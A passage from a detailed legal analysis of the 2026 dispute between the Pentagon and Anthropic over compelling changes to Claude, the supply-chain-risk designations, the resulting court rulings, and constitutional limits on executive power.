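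The Act is therefore in force until 11 December, with the same powers Hegseth threatened to use. If Congress lets it lapse again, the President loses the powers in Title I. Some other provisions do not expire, including one that protects companies from damages for harm they cause by obeying an order.

The executive branch does not seem to expect a long lapse. The Department of the Interior, which recently received Title I powers over energy, scheduled a rule for publication on 4 December that sets out how it will place priority orders and allocate supplies.

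A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow the use of Title I only during a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to none in April, though the Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August. Under the bill, the President could still use Title I by declaring a national emergency himself. President Trump declared one over energy in January 2025, and he could declare another over AI. He would at least have to do so publicly, whereas Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting.

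### Dropping the contractual limits

Rozenshtein treats a demand for the same model on different terms separately from an order to retrain Claude. The government has the better case for the first demand, because the model itself would not change.

The Department of Commerce runs the priority order system for most of industry under title 15 of the federal regulations. A company generally has to accept a priority, or "rated", order and may not impose different terms from those it gives comparable ordinary customers, according to the copy of section 700.13 on CustomsMobile. The same section lets a seller reject an order if the buyer will not meet "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the seller does not supply. But these exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019).

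Anthropic could argue that the two red lines are regularly established terms, because it has never sold Claude to the government without them. The department could reply that "terms of sale or payment" means matters such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic's usage terms were not regularly established, since the company had already negotiated most of them away. Anthropic has the better argument on the wording, because limits on use are ordinary terms in a software licence, and a seller that gives up some terms can still apply others to every customer.

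However, the opening words of the exception let the Secretary of Commerce cancel it. Hegseth could not have done this himself, because presidents have delegated the relevant Title I powers to Commerce rather than to the military. He would have needed the Secretary of Commerce or the President to act, and persuading one of them in February 2026 would probably not have been difficult.

The government could also rely on the allocation power. If the President may allocate a service "upon such conditions" as he chooses, perhaps he may allocate Claude to the military on condition that Anthropic does not restrict its lawful use. Bullock did not think either side's argument was "a slam dunk", but Rozenshtein thinks the broad language somewhat favours the government.

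Commerce's own rules describe a narrower power, reserving allocation for cases where priority orders cannot produce enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy. That makes sense for copper, since a tonne used for shells cannot also be used for telephone wire. Computing capacity can run short in the same way, but the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for more purposes, and was not complaining of a shortage.

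Under eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must comply with an allocation order and may not respond with higher prices or discriminatory terms. The rule compares the company's terms with those it offered before the order, and Anthropic's limits were already in place. So the rule would stop a company from inventing a restriction to frustrate an order, but it does not obviously require the company to drop an existing one. The government would answer that the statute is broader than the regulations that implement it.

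Anthropic would then invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly if it means to give the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just relied on this doctrine to strike down most of the President's emergency tariffs. If "upon such conditions" lets the President change what a seller may forbid, he could do so for any product with a military use, from satellite photographs to medical records. Congress probably did not mean to grant such a broad power in 1950 with a phrase about allocating scarce goods.

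But the doctrine helps less here than it did with the tariffs. Congress plainly intended the Defense Production Act to let the President give orders to companies, so the only dispute is how far those orders can go. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh also wrote separately that the Supreme Court had not applied the doctrine to national security, where Congress usually wants to give the President discretion. No other justice joined his opinion, but a government lawyer would certainly quote it.

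No court has decided whether Title I can remove limits on how a buyer uses a product. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, who said the government had never used the Act on a company "to dictate its terms of service". He expected the government to lose. The Act's text seems to make the case closer than that, particularly if Commerce first cancelled the exception for regular terms. The government would have had a much easier case if it had only wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude on the old terms during the six-month phase-out, because it would have been ordering an existing product on its usual terms.

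### Ordering a retrained model

The exception for "an item not supplied" applies more directly if the government asks for a model that Anthropic has never made. Baker reports that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make companies accept contracts for things the companies do not ordinarily produce. He thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and that it did not.

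A president has claimed this power, which seems to support the agencies, but no judge has confirmed it against a company that objected. In March 2020, during the pandemic, President Trump directed his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which a car company does not normally build. General Motors was already preparing to build them with a medical device maker, and it did not challenge the order.

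The government could also argue from the Act's text that retraining Claude is a service. The Act covers services as well as goods, and its definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. The department could add that Anthropic had already made Claude Gov less restrictive than commercial Claude for national security customers, so adjusting refusals for the government was work it regularly did. Anthropic would answer that it had never done this work for the purposes it had ruled out, and that modifying a product for one buyer does not mean a company offers every modification a buyer might want.

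The government's case is weaker here than over contract terms, but it could still succeed. A small change, such as correcting refusals to analyse foreign intercepts, would resemble work that Anthropic already sells. An order to build a model that selects and attacks targets on its own would go well beyond that, and a court would probably want a clearer statute.

Dodge also said the Act had never compelled a company to produce something "that it's deemed unsafe", but the production of Agent Orange came close. In the 1960s, chemical companies made the herbicide for the Vietnam War to the government's specifications, under priority orders backed by the Act. It contained a toxic dioxin, and veterans later sued the manufacturers, who paid to settle and then asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court ruled against the manufacturers in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that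 the Act's protection for companies that obey orders was a defence against liability and did not entitle them to reimbursement.

Dodge's statement can still be right despite this example, because the companies already sold the herbicide's ingredients commercially and did not refuse the orders on safety grounds. A developer that objects beforehand and explains in detail why its model would fail is in a different position. But Title I has no exemption for products their makers consider dangerous, and much of what armies buy is dangerous by design. Anthropic's safety objection would matter mainly as evidence that the government was asking for something the company did not make, or could not make well enough to deliver.

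### The All Writs Act and Apple's iPhone software

If Title I does not cover retraining, the government needs another authority. Export controls, which the Department of Commerce reportedly placed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, can stop a developer from supplying a model but cannot force it to supply one. The All Writs Act, first passed in 1789, looks more promising because it lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their other powers. The FBI used it in the best-known attempt to force a technology company to write software.

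In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the husband's employer had issued to him, but it did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software, for that phone only, that would disable the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The phone would accept the software only if Apple signed it with its own cryptographic key.

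Apple asked the judge to withdraw the order. It argued that the All Writs Act fills gaps in a court's procedures and doesn't let judges grant the government a power that Congress has chosen not to give. It also argued that the burden was too great, because six to ten employees would need an estimated two to four weeks to write the software, and similar requests would keep coming once it existed. Apple also claimed that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech.

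The judge never ruled on these arguments. The day before the March hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another possible way into the phone. A week later, the government had the data and no longer needed Apple's help.

In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge did rule, and refused to order Apple to unlock a phone. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The phone ran an older system, which Apple could already unlock without writing new software, so he rejected an easier demand than the one in California. But his ruling does not bind other judges, and the government dropped its appeal after someone supplied the passcode.

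The All Writs Act is less useful to the government in a dispute like Anthropic's than it was against Apple. The FBI had a search warrant that Apple's help would have let it carry out. The Department of War wanted a model for years of general military work, and no court had ordered that work or needed it to do its own job. A judge might use the Act to make Anthropic help with a particular search, for example by retrieving a suspect's conversations, but it would be a very strange basis for an order to build a military model.

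Rozenshtein notes that the contrast also helps the government in one respect, because the All Writs Act contains no power over industry, whereas Title I was written to compel companies. A court that would have sided with Apple could still decide that Congress had authorised an order to Anthropic.

### Whether training or output is speech

Even a valid statute cannot authorise an order that violates the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. Anthropic could try to argue that forcing it to retrain Claude would likewise compel speech.

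The comparison is weak for contract terms. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that cut off federal funding to schools that gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The Court held unanimously that the statute regulated what the schools did rather than what they said, and that nobody would take the recruiters' presence as the schools' endorsement of military policy. Supplying software without a restrictive clause looks similar, although Anthropic would have to give the military better terms than anyone else gets, while the schools only had to give equal access.

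Retraining is closer to writing. Anthropic's employees wrote Claude's constitution, and a government order to change the model's values might require them to write new principles, or thousands of example answers, in favour of things they oppose. Somebody would have to write answers in which a model explains why it is right to fire on a target without asking a human. This writing seems to deserve at least as much protection as the wedding websites in 303 Creative v. Elenis, where the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create websites expressing messages she disagreed with.

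But much retraining doesn't require engineers to write down an opinion. They could reward a model for correctly matching names to phone records without writing anything about whether the matching is justified. American courts have accepted that computer code can be protected expression, as a federal appeals court did in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), but they allow more regulation of what the code does than of what it expresses. A model that ranks targets for an artillery unit performs a function, since the unit uses the ranking to choose targets rather than to learn Anthropic's opinion of the war.

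Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about their feeds as expression. The majority left open whether this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a decision made by AI would express anyone's view. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Developers also tend to say they cannot fully predict what their models will write, which makes it awkward to claim each answer as their own message. On a classified network, hardly anyone outside the government would see the answers.

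If a court found that forced retraining compels speech about Anthropic's values, the government would normally have to show a compelling need that it could not meet in a less intrusive way. National security would count as a compelling need. The department would have trouble showing that it had no less intrusive option, because Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had no such concerns, which suggests the department could use one of them instead. No appeals court has decided whether training a model is protected expression, so a company that relied on this argument alone would take a considerable risk.

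### Taking weights and paying for them

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property the amendment covers. Model weights probably qualify, because a developer keeps them secret and the secrecy makes them valuable.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential research on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. The Court held that the agency might owe compensation for revealing or using research submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. The agency owed nothing for research submitted later, because by then companies could see from the statute what the agency might do with it. The terms of delivery therefore matter a great deal to a developer that hands a model to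 a government. If the contract forbids the government to copy or alter the weights, the developer has a promise to rely on, as Monsanto did for the research it submitted in those six years.

The case is less favorable to developers on remedies. Monsanto wanted to stop the agency from using its research, and the Court said that a company usually cannot block a lawful taking if it can sue for payment afterwards. Payment would not resolve Anthropic's objection, which was never about the price. If the government could lawfully take the weights, it would owe the company compensation under the Constitution, but the department could keep the model.

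The government needs a statute before it can lawfully take property. The Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because he lacked that authority. The original Defense Production Act contained a power to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let it expire in 1953. This suggests that Title I of the Act does not let the President simply take a model's weights.

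The government could respond that it would be allocating "materials" or ordering a copy, rather than requisitioning anything. Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for an item it produces only for its own use and has not recently sold. Anthropic sells access to its models and delivers copies of Claude Gov to run on military systems, but an ordinary sale does not include the right to open the weights and retrain them. If the department already has an unlocked copy, this argument matters little, because the dispute would then be about what the department may do with property it already holds.

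The Military Selective Service Act of 1948, best known as the law on conscription, still lets the President place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If a company refuses, the President can seize its plant, with fair compensation. Congress had factories in mind, and seizing a data centre would not make a developer's researchers willing to work for the government. But the Act's wording may come closer to authorising an order for model weights than anything in Title I of the Defense Production Act, though no court has considered whether it covers software.

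Under section 1498 of title 28, if a government agency uses a patented invention or copies a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for compensation but cannot get an order to stop. The Navy once installed a German company's 3D graphics program on several hundred thousand computers without meeting a condition in its licence. After years of litigation, the company won about $154,000, a tiny fraction of what it had asked for. An agency that already had Claude's weights could similarly copy them beyond its licence and expect to pay compensation without being ordered to stop.

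Section 1498 does not require anyone to hand over a secret, and it does not cover trade secrets. It is unclear whether weights qualify for copyright, because American law requires a human author and a training program calculates the weights. If they do not qualify, a developer has to rely on its contract and on trade secret law.

Pricing the weights would be difficult too. Owners usually receive the market value of what the government takes, but no one sells an unrestricted copy of a leading frontier model, so a judge would have no comparable sale to use. The developer would keep its own copy, and its loss would depend on how well the government guarded the other one. If that copy leaked to a competitor, the developer could lose much of its business.

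### Researchers who resign

A government that holds the weights still needs people to improve the model. Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes "contracts of employment" from the contracts the President can require anyone to perform. He may be able to order Anthropic to develop a model, but he cannot use the Act to order its researchers to keep working there.

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, prevents Congress from filling this gap with a law against quitting. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice let the state convict workers of fraud for leaving a job after taking an advance on their wages. The Court later defined involuntary servitude as work forced by physical or legal coercion, which would include a threat to imprison an engineer who resigned. The amendment protects people, so a company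 probably could not invoke it against an order to perform a contract.

Military conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918, and Congress could in principle draft machine learning engineers and assign them to a laboratory. The President's power to draft people expired in 1973, so he would need a new law. Even then, the Army would have trouble telling whether a drafted researcher who produced no ideas was withholding them.

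Suppose the government orders Anthropic to retrain Claude by March, and the twelve people who know how to do it resign in January. The company must still try with its remaining staff, but it commits a crime only if it wilfully fails to perform. It could tell the department that it cannot meet the date and offer a later one, as Commerce's rules require in such cases. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the company could have done better. Emails from executives encouraging the resignations would make that fairly easy. Without such emails, a judge would have to compare the unfinished model with one the company might have built, which no court has had to do under Title I.

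The table sets out the best legal arguments for and against each demand that goes beyond supply on agreed terms.

| Demand | Strongest legal basis | Strongest objection | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the contractual limits | The power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President chooses | Allocation is meant for shortages, and sellers may normally keep their regular terms | Whether Title I can override a seller's limits on use |
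| Retrain the model | Title I's coverage of services, including the development of critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, and making it may compel speech | Whether Title I covers products a company does not make, and whether ordering retraining compels speech |
| Hand over the weights | A compulsory order for "articles or materials" under the 1948 conscription law, with compensation | Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953 | Whether either statute reaches model weights, and what they are worth |
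| Keep improving the model | A priority contract for development work | Title I excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment lets researchers quit | How much a company must achieve after its researchers leave |

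## Whether the government may blacklist a developer that refuses

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic but eventually excluded it instead. Nobody in the dispute contests that the government may stop buying Claude. When Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first blocked the government's measures on 26 March, she did not require the department to use Claude and left it free to move to other suppliers. She repeated in August that it could choose any AI vendor.

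If the department only stops buying Claude, a contractor can still use Claude to write logistics software for the army, and the department makes no official finding that Anthropic is dangerous. The government went much further by extending its restrictions to civilian agencies and the private business of military contractors, and by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 supply chain act to go straight to the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from hearing them. It brought its other claims in California.

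### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed section 3252 of title 10 after it grew worried in 2010 that the global trade in information technology had left the military open to attack through its suppliers. The section covers only national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence. Section 4713 of title 41, enacted by the 2018 Act, gives the head of any agency a similar power over information technology more generally.

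| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what aim or effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's use |
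| Who holds the power | The Secretary of War | The head of any agency |
| Who reviews its use | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the section 3252 definition. She read it as aimed at covert attacks, and noted that the department's own 2012 instructions attributed the threat to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had announced its limits and argued for them in public. Emil Michael had written in his memo that such strict terms met the definition because they gave the company a veto over operations. Judge Lin replied that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or holding out for particular terms. If it did, she reasoned, the statute would hardly restrict the Secretary.

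The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements suggested it might secretly damage a future model if it did not get its way. They had no evidence of such a plan, and months of cordial negotiation made one seem unlikely. Judge Lin was willing to give the department "maximum deference" on security and still found no basis for the designation. Thayer agreed with her that invoking national security must not end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to change suppliers, but not to treat Anthropic as an adversary.

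The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg reported that at the argument in May, Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess it.

Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" refers to things like malicious code and compromised foreign equipment. Katsas saw no reason to read the word so narrowly, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He reasoned that because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, it deliberately manipulates how the product works, and he called this a "certainty" rather than a risk. The Ukrainian outlet Channel 24's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження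 Claude* adds that the majority thought "deny" could describe Anthropic's refusal to let the government use some of Claude's abilities.

Katsas did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But according to ETV Bharat, he wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, because the word "adversary" in section 3252 implies bad intent and "any person", in the definition he applied, does not. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the definitions.

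The majority's reading still has a weakness, because it gives the word "maliciously" no effect in section 4713's phrase "maliciously introduce unwanted function". If every deliberate design choice that blocks a use counts as manipulation, a supplier who adds an unwanted function with good intentions is manipulating the product anyway. Judges normally assume that Congress chooses different words for a reason, though, which supports treating the two statutes differently. Defenders of the majority can also answer that Congress added "otherwise manipulate" to catch whatever the list missed. That is a fair way to read a catch-all, but it excludes very little, since programmers deliberately build all software to do some things and not others.

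Oddly, the reading might also give a better defence to a developer that trained no restrictions into its model and relied entirely on a contract. Anthropic's two red lines were contract terms, while the manipulation that Katsas described was training. OpenAI runs its own classifiers on the department's requests and claims full discretion over them, so it may fit the majority's definition more plainly than Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

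### A drone with an altitude limit

The difference between the two readings is easier to see with a simpler product. Suppose a company sells the army a small surveillance drone whose software keeps it below 120 metres to avoid hitting aircraft. The company prints this limit on the box. The army later decides it needs to fly the drones at 300 metres, out of range of rifle fire, and the company refuses to remove the limit. Assume that the drone's software falls under both statutes.

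Under Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, the company is not a supply chain risk, because the army received exactly the drone described on the box and nobody subverted anything. The company probably would be a risk if it had secretly programmed the drones to crash over a particular country.

On the majority's reading of section 4713, the printed limit is probably a supply chain risk. The company is a "person", it deliberately designed the drone not to climb, and it is denying the army a use the army wants. Neither the company's concern for aircraft nor its honesty about the limit helps its case.

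This seems a strange use of the word "risk", because the army knows what the drone will do and can buy another one. Claude is a harder case because no test shows every request that a language model will refuse, whereas an officer can measure the drone's ceiling in an afternoon. The majority relied partly on this uncertainty, but the definition does not require it, so the drone maker could not escape the definition by showing that its product is predictable.

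Under either statute, the official must do more than apply the definition. He must also find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. In this example, the army can obviously use a milder measure by requiring every drone used in its work to reach 300 metres. The breadth of the definition would matter much less if judges enforced the condition on less intrusive measures. But if they accept the Secretary's word that no such measure is available, any manufacturer whose product has a built-in limit depends on his restraint to avoid exclusion.

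### Milder measures and the order of events

Judge Lin did enforce the condition. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but she treated the declaration as boilerplate because she found nothing in the record to suggest that anyone had considered one.

The department had also broken one of its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He explained that a reorganisation in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the department had not changed the rule. The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Judge Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

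The department's best argument for needing a designation was that its ordinary buying powers do not let it keep Anthropic out of subcontracts. Judge Lin rejected this argument partly because Michael's memo never mentioned it, and partly because existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. Her first objection is more convincing, because the existing rules apply mainly to firms already suspended or debarred and exempt subcontracts for commercial off-the-shelf products. Still, the department could probably have told its contractors in writing not to use Claude in their work for it, without declaring that Anthropic might be a saboteur.

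The order of events added to Judge Lin's doubts, and she inferred that the department had written its reasons to fit a decision it had already made. Hegseth signed the designation only two working days after announcing it. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court had accepted that an agency reconsidered a policy in good faith after officials had stated their preference, but that agency took six weeks.

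She also found the government's later behaviour hard to explain. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. That month, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. A government can sensibly use a supplier for one task while distrusting it for another, but if officials trusted Anthropic enough to run its newest model at the National Security Agency, they needed to explain why they had to exclude the company from military systems entirely.

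The D.C. Circuit majority accepted Hegseth's finding under the 2018 Act. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic argued that an immediate designation was not the only reasonable option, but the court rejected this. Judge Lin and the majority therefore disagree about how much evidence a Secretary needs to convince a court that he had no alternative.

### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say, even through steps it could lawfully take for another reason. An agency may end a contract because a supplier delivers late, but not because the supplier's chief executive criticised the President.

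To prove retaliation under the test Judge Lin applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

Judge Lin rejected the government's argument that Anthropic had only been haggling over a contract, which was not speech. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court had treated a public-sector union's bargaining as speech of great public concern because its demands affected public spending. Amodei had told Hegseth, and then the public, why he thought the military should not use AI in certain ways, which also goes beyond a private commercial matter.

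Nobody disputed that the government's response would discourage speech. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The government's motive was the difficult part. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of a "master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael complained in his memo that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", and cited its conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown. Judge Lin also pointed out that the measures came the day after Amodei's public statement, and that officials announced them on social media before completing the paperwork. She thought fear of sabotage would give officials little reason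 to proceed in that order, but a wish to make an example of a critic would explain it.

The timing is less clear than she suggests. Hegseth threatened the designation before Amodei's public statement and carried out the threat when Amodei refused. This fits the government's claim that it would have acted the same if Anthropic had refused privately.

Judge Lin had two good answers. First, Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and nobody in the department had called them a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. Second, the government's lawyers had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that was the real danger, signing the new clause on 27 February would not have removed it, so the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation. The breadth of the measures also counts against the government, because a dispute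 over two contract terms gives no obvious reason to bar a weapons manufacturer's marketing department from using Claude.

Judge Lin regarded the ban as an exercise of sovereign power, so she declined to use the more lenient test for a government acting as an employer or a customer. Under that test, courts weigh the value of the speech against the government's need to run its operations. The test began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher who criticised his school board in a newspaper. The government's lawyer conceded that the test does not apply to actions outside a contractual relationship.

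She added that the government would also have lost under the more lenient test, because the measures went far beyond what it needed to protect its systems. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not say yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the same claim, that the department had punished Anthropic for its speech. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

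This addresses a narrower complaint than the one Judge Lin upheld. In the California case, the speech that mattered most was Anthropic's public criticism of the department's demand. Hegseth may not have cared much that Anthropic, like many companies, supports AI regulation, but an official could be indifferent to that and still be furious that the company had embarrassed him in the press.

The courts also reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the department's own work, while Judge Lin considered the President's order and the ban on contractors as well. Sweeping measures look more like punishment, but she found the section 3252 designation retaliatory too. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld, during the same quarrel and a day after Michael finished his memo, so it is hard to believe that he signed one to punish a critic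 and the other only because of a contract term.

### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away a person's liberty or property. Damage to reputation counts as such a loss only if the government also takes away a legal right, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices naming a woman as an excessive drinker, which made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a chance to object first.

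The D.C. Circuit itself applied the rule on 18 August 2026, in a case that the laser sensor maker Hesai brought after the Pentagon listed it as a "Chinese military company". The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Judge Lin relied on this decision nine days later. The government had publicly called Anthropic a danger to the country and taken away its right to compete for federal work like any other company.

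Before acting in such cases, the government normally has to warn the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. In an emergency it can take these steps afterwards, for example if advance warning would lead a suspected terrorist group to move its money. Judge Lin saw no emergency here, because the department had tested the Claude models it was using and it alone would decide whether to install a new one.

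A warning might have been useful. Anthropic could have sent a short letter correcting Michael's belief that the company had access to deployed models, but it learned of his reasoning only after it had sued.

The 2018 Act usually requires notice before an exclusion but lets an agency delay it for "an urgent national security interest". Anthropic received notice the day after Hegseth's determination. The D.C. Circuit majority held that this was enough because the department promptly told the company of the exclusion and its rationale, then gave it a fair opportunity to contest them. Anthropic asked the department to reconsider and received a decision by 4 June, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. A second petition, apparently challenging that decision, joined the first later in June.

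The government can argue that an earlier warning would have changed nothing, since Hegseth kept the designation even after Anthropic corrected Michael's mistake. But officials have much more to lose by reversing a decision once they have announced it to the whole country, so their refusal in June does not show what they would have done in February. The lack of an earlier warning is also in some tension with what the D.C. Circuit required for Hesai. The 2018 Act's special provision for urgent cases may explain the difference, but a statute cannot excuse the government from due process, and a court still has to ask whether the case was really urgent.

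### How much of the ban survives

The department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The D.C. Circuit upheld this part, which is a serious penalty for a company that sells to the military through Amazon, Palantir and others.

Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic remains void. The government conceded that no statute supported the order and asked Judge Lin to ignore it, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant to exceed his powers. She rejected that argument because Hegseth had written that the order was final and took effect immediately, nobody had withdrawn it, and in March the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Amazon and Google can therefore keep supplying computing to Anthropic without risking their defence contracts, at least legally.

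Judge Lin also held that agencies could not carry out the President's order to all agencies, because it was meant to punish speech, though she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that he had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling covers agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of State that had acted on his post. Each may still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

The two rulings could conflict over civilian agencies. Any agency head can use the 2018 Act, and under the majority's reading, Claude's training satisfies the definition wherever the government uses the model. If the Secretary of the Treasury and a dozen other agency heads each signed a determination, they could restore much of the ban that Judge Lin blocked. Anthropic would have to challenge each determination in the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling would count against it. Anthropic might also tell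 Judge Lin that the agencies were using the Act to carry out the President's order, in breach of her injunction. The government would reply that Congress has barred courts other than the D.C. Circuit from reviewing such determinations.

The rulings also show how a future Secretary could exclude a developer with less legal risk. The Secretary could use the 2018 Act instead of section 3252, base the decision on a contract term, have staff record the alternatives they considered, and avoid posting on social media until that record was complete. The rule against retaliation would still forbid punishing a critic, but the critic would have much less evidence. Judge Lin could rule so confidently on motive partly because Hegseth and the President had stated their motives publicly.

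### Where the litigation stands

Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March blocks the section 3252 designation, the President's order and the ban on contractors, but the other designation remains in force. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

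Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act during the case. On 8 April all three judges, including Henderson, refused. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, they accepted that Anthropic would suffer some harm that money could not later repair, and said they were not yet deciding who was right. In the D.C. Circuit record, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

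The department's defeat in California on 27 August therefore did not oblige it to allow the use of Claude again. The other designation was still in force, and under its original timetable the department was due to finish removing Claude within days of Judge Lin's ruling. The government asked her to delay her permanent injunction for a week. She refused, noting that it had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

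After the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the decision "completely validates the Department's position", ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic pointed to its victory in California and said it was considering further review. In mid-November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that contractors who rely on Claude in government work still risked breaching their contracts, and that the risk would last unless Anthropic won.

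On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November. The court had not ruled by then, and the exclusion stays in force until it does. If the court denies the petition, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The Ninth Circuit appeal has lost most of its importance because it concerns only the preliminary injunction, which Judge Lin's final decision in August superseded. The September ruling removed the reason for pausing that appeal, but to get her findings on retaliation and due process reversed, the government would have to appeal the August judgment itself. If it did so and lost, two federal appeals courts would disagree about why Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in.

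## How the constitution restrains the executive's own use of AI

Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the government can get a frontier model from OpenAI or xAI. The Constitution governs what the President may then do with it, and gives Congress and the courts ways to check him. His need for many people to carry out his orders also restrains him, but AI could reduce that need.

### The steel seizure

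In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that a stoppage would leave soldiers short of weapons, so he ordered Charles Sawyer, his Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution itself. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike.

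Two statutes then in force, the 1948 conscription law and the original Defense Production Act, allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it.

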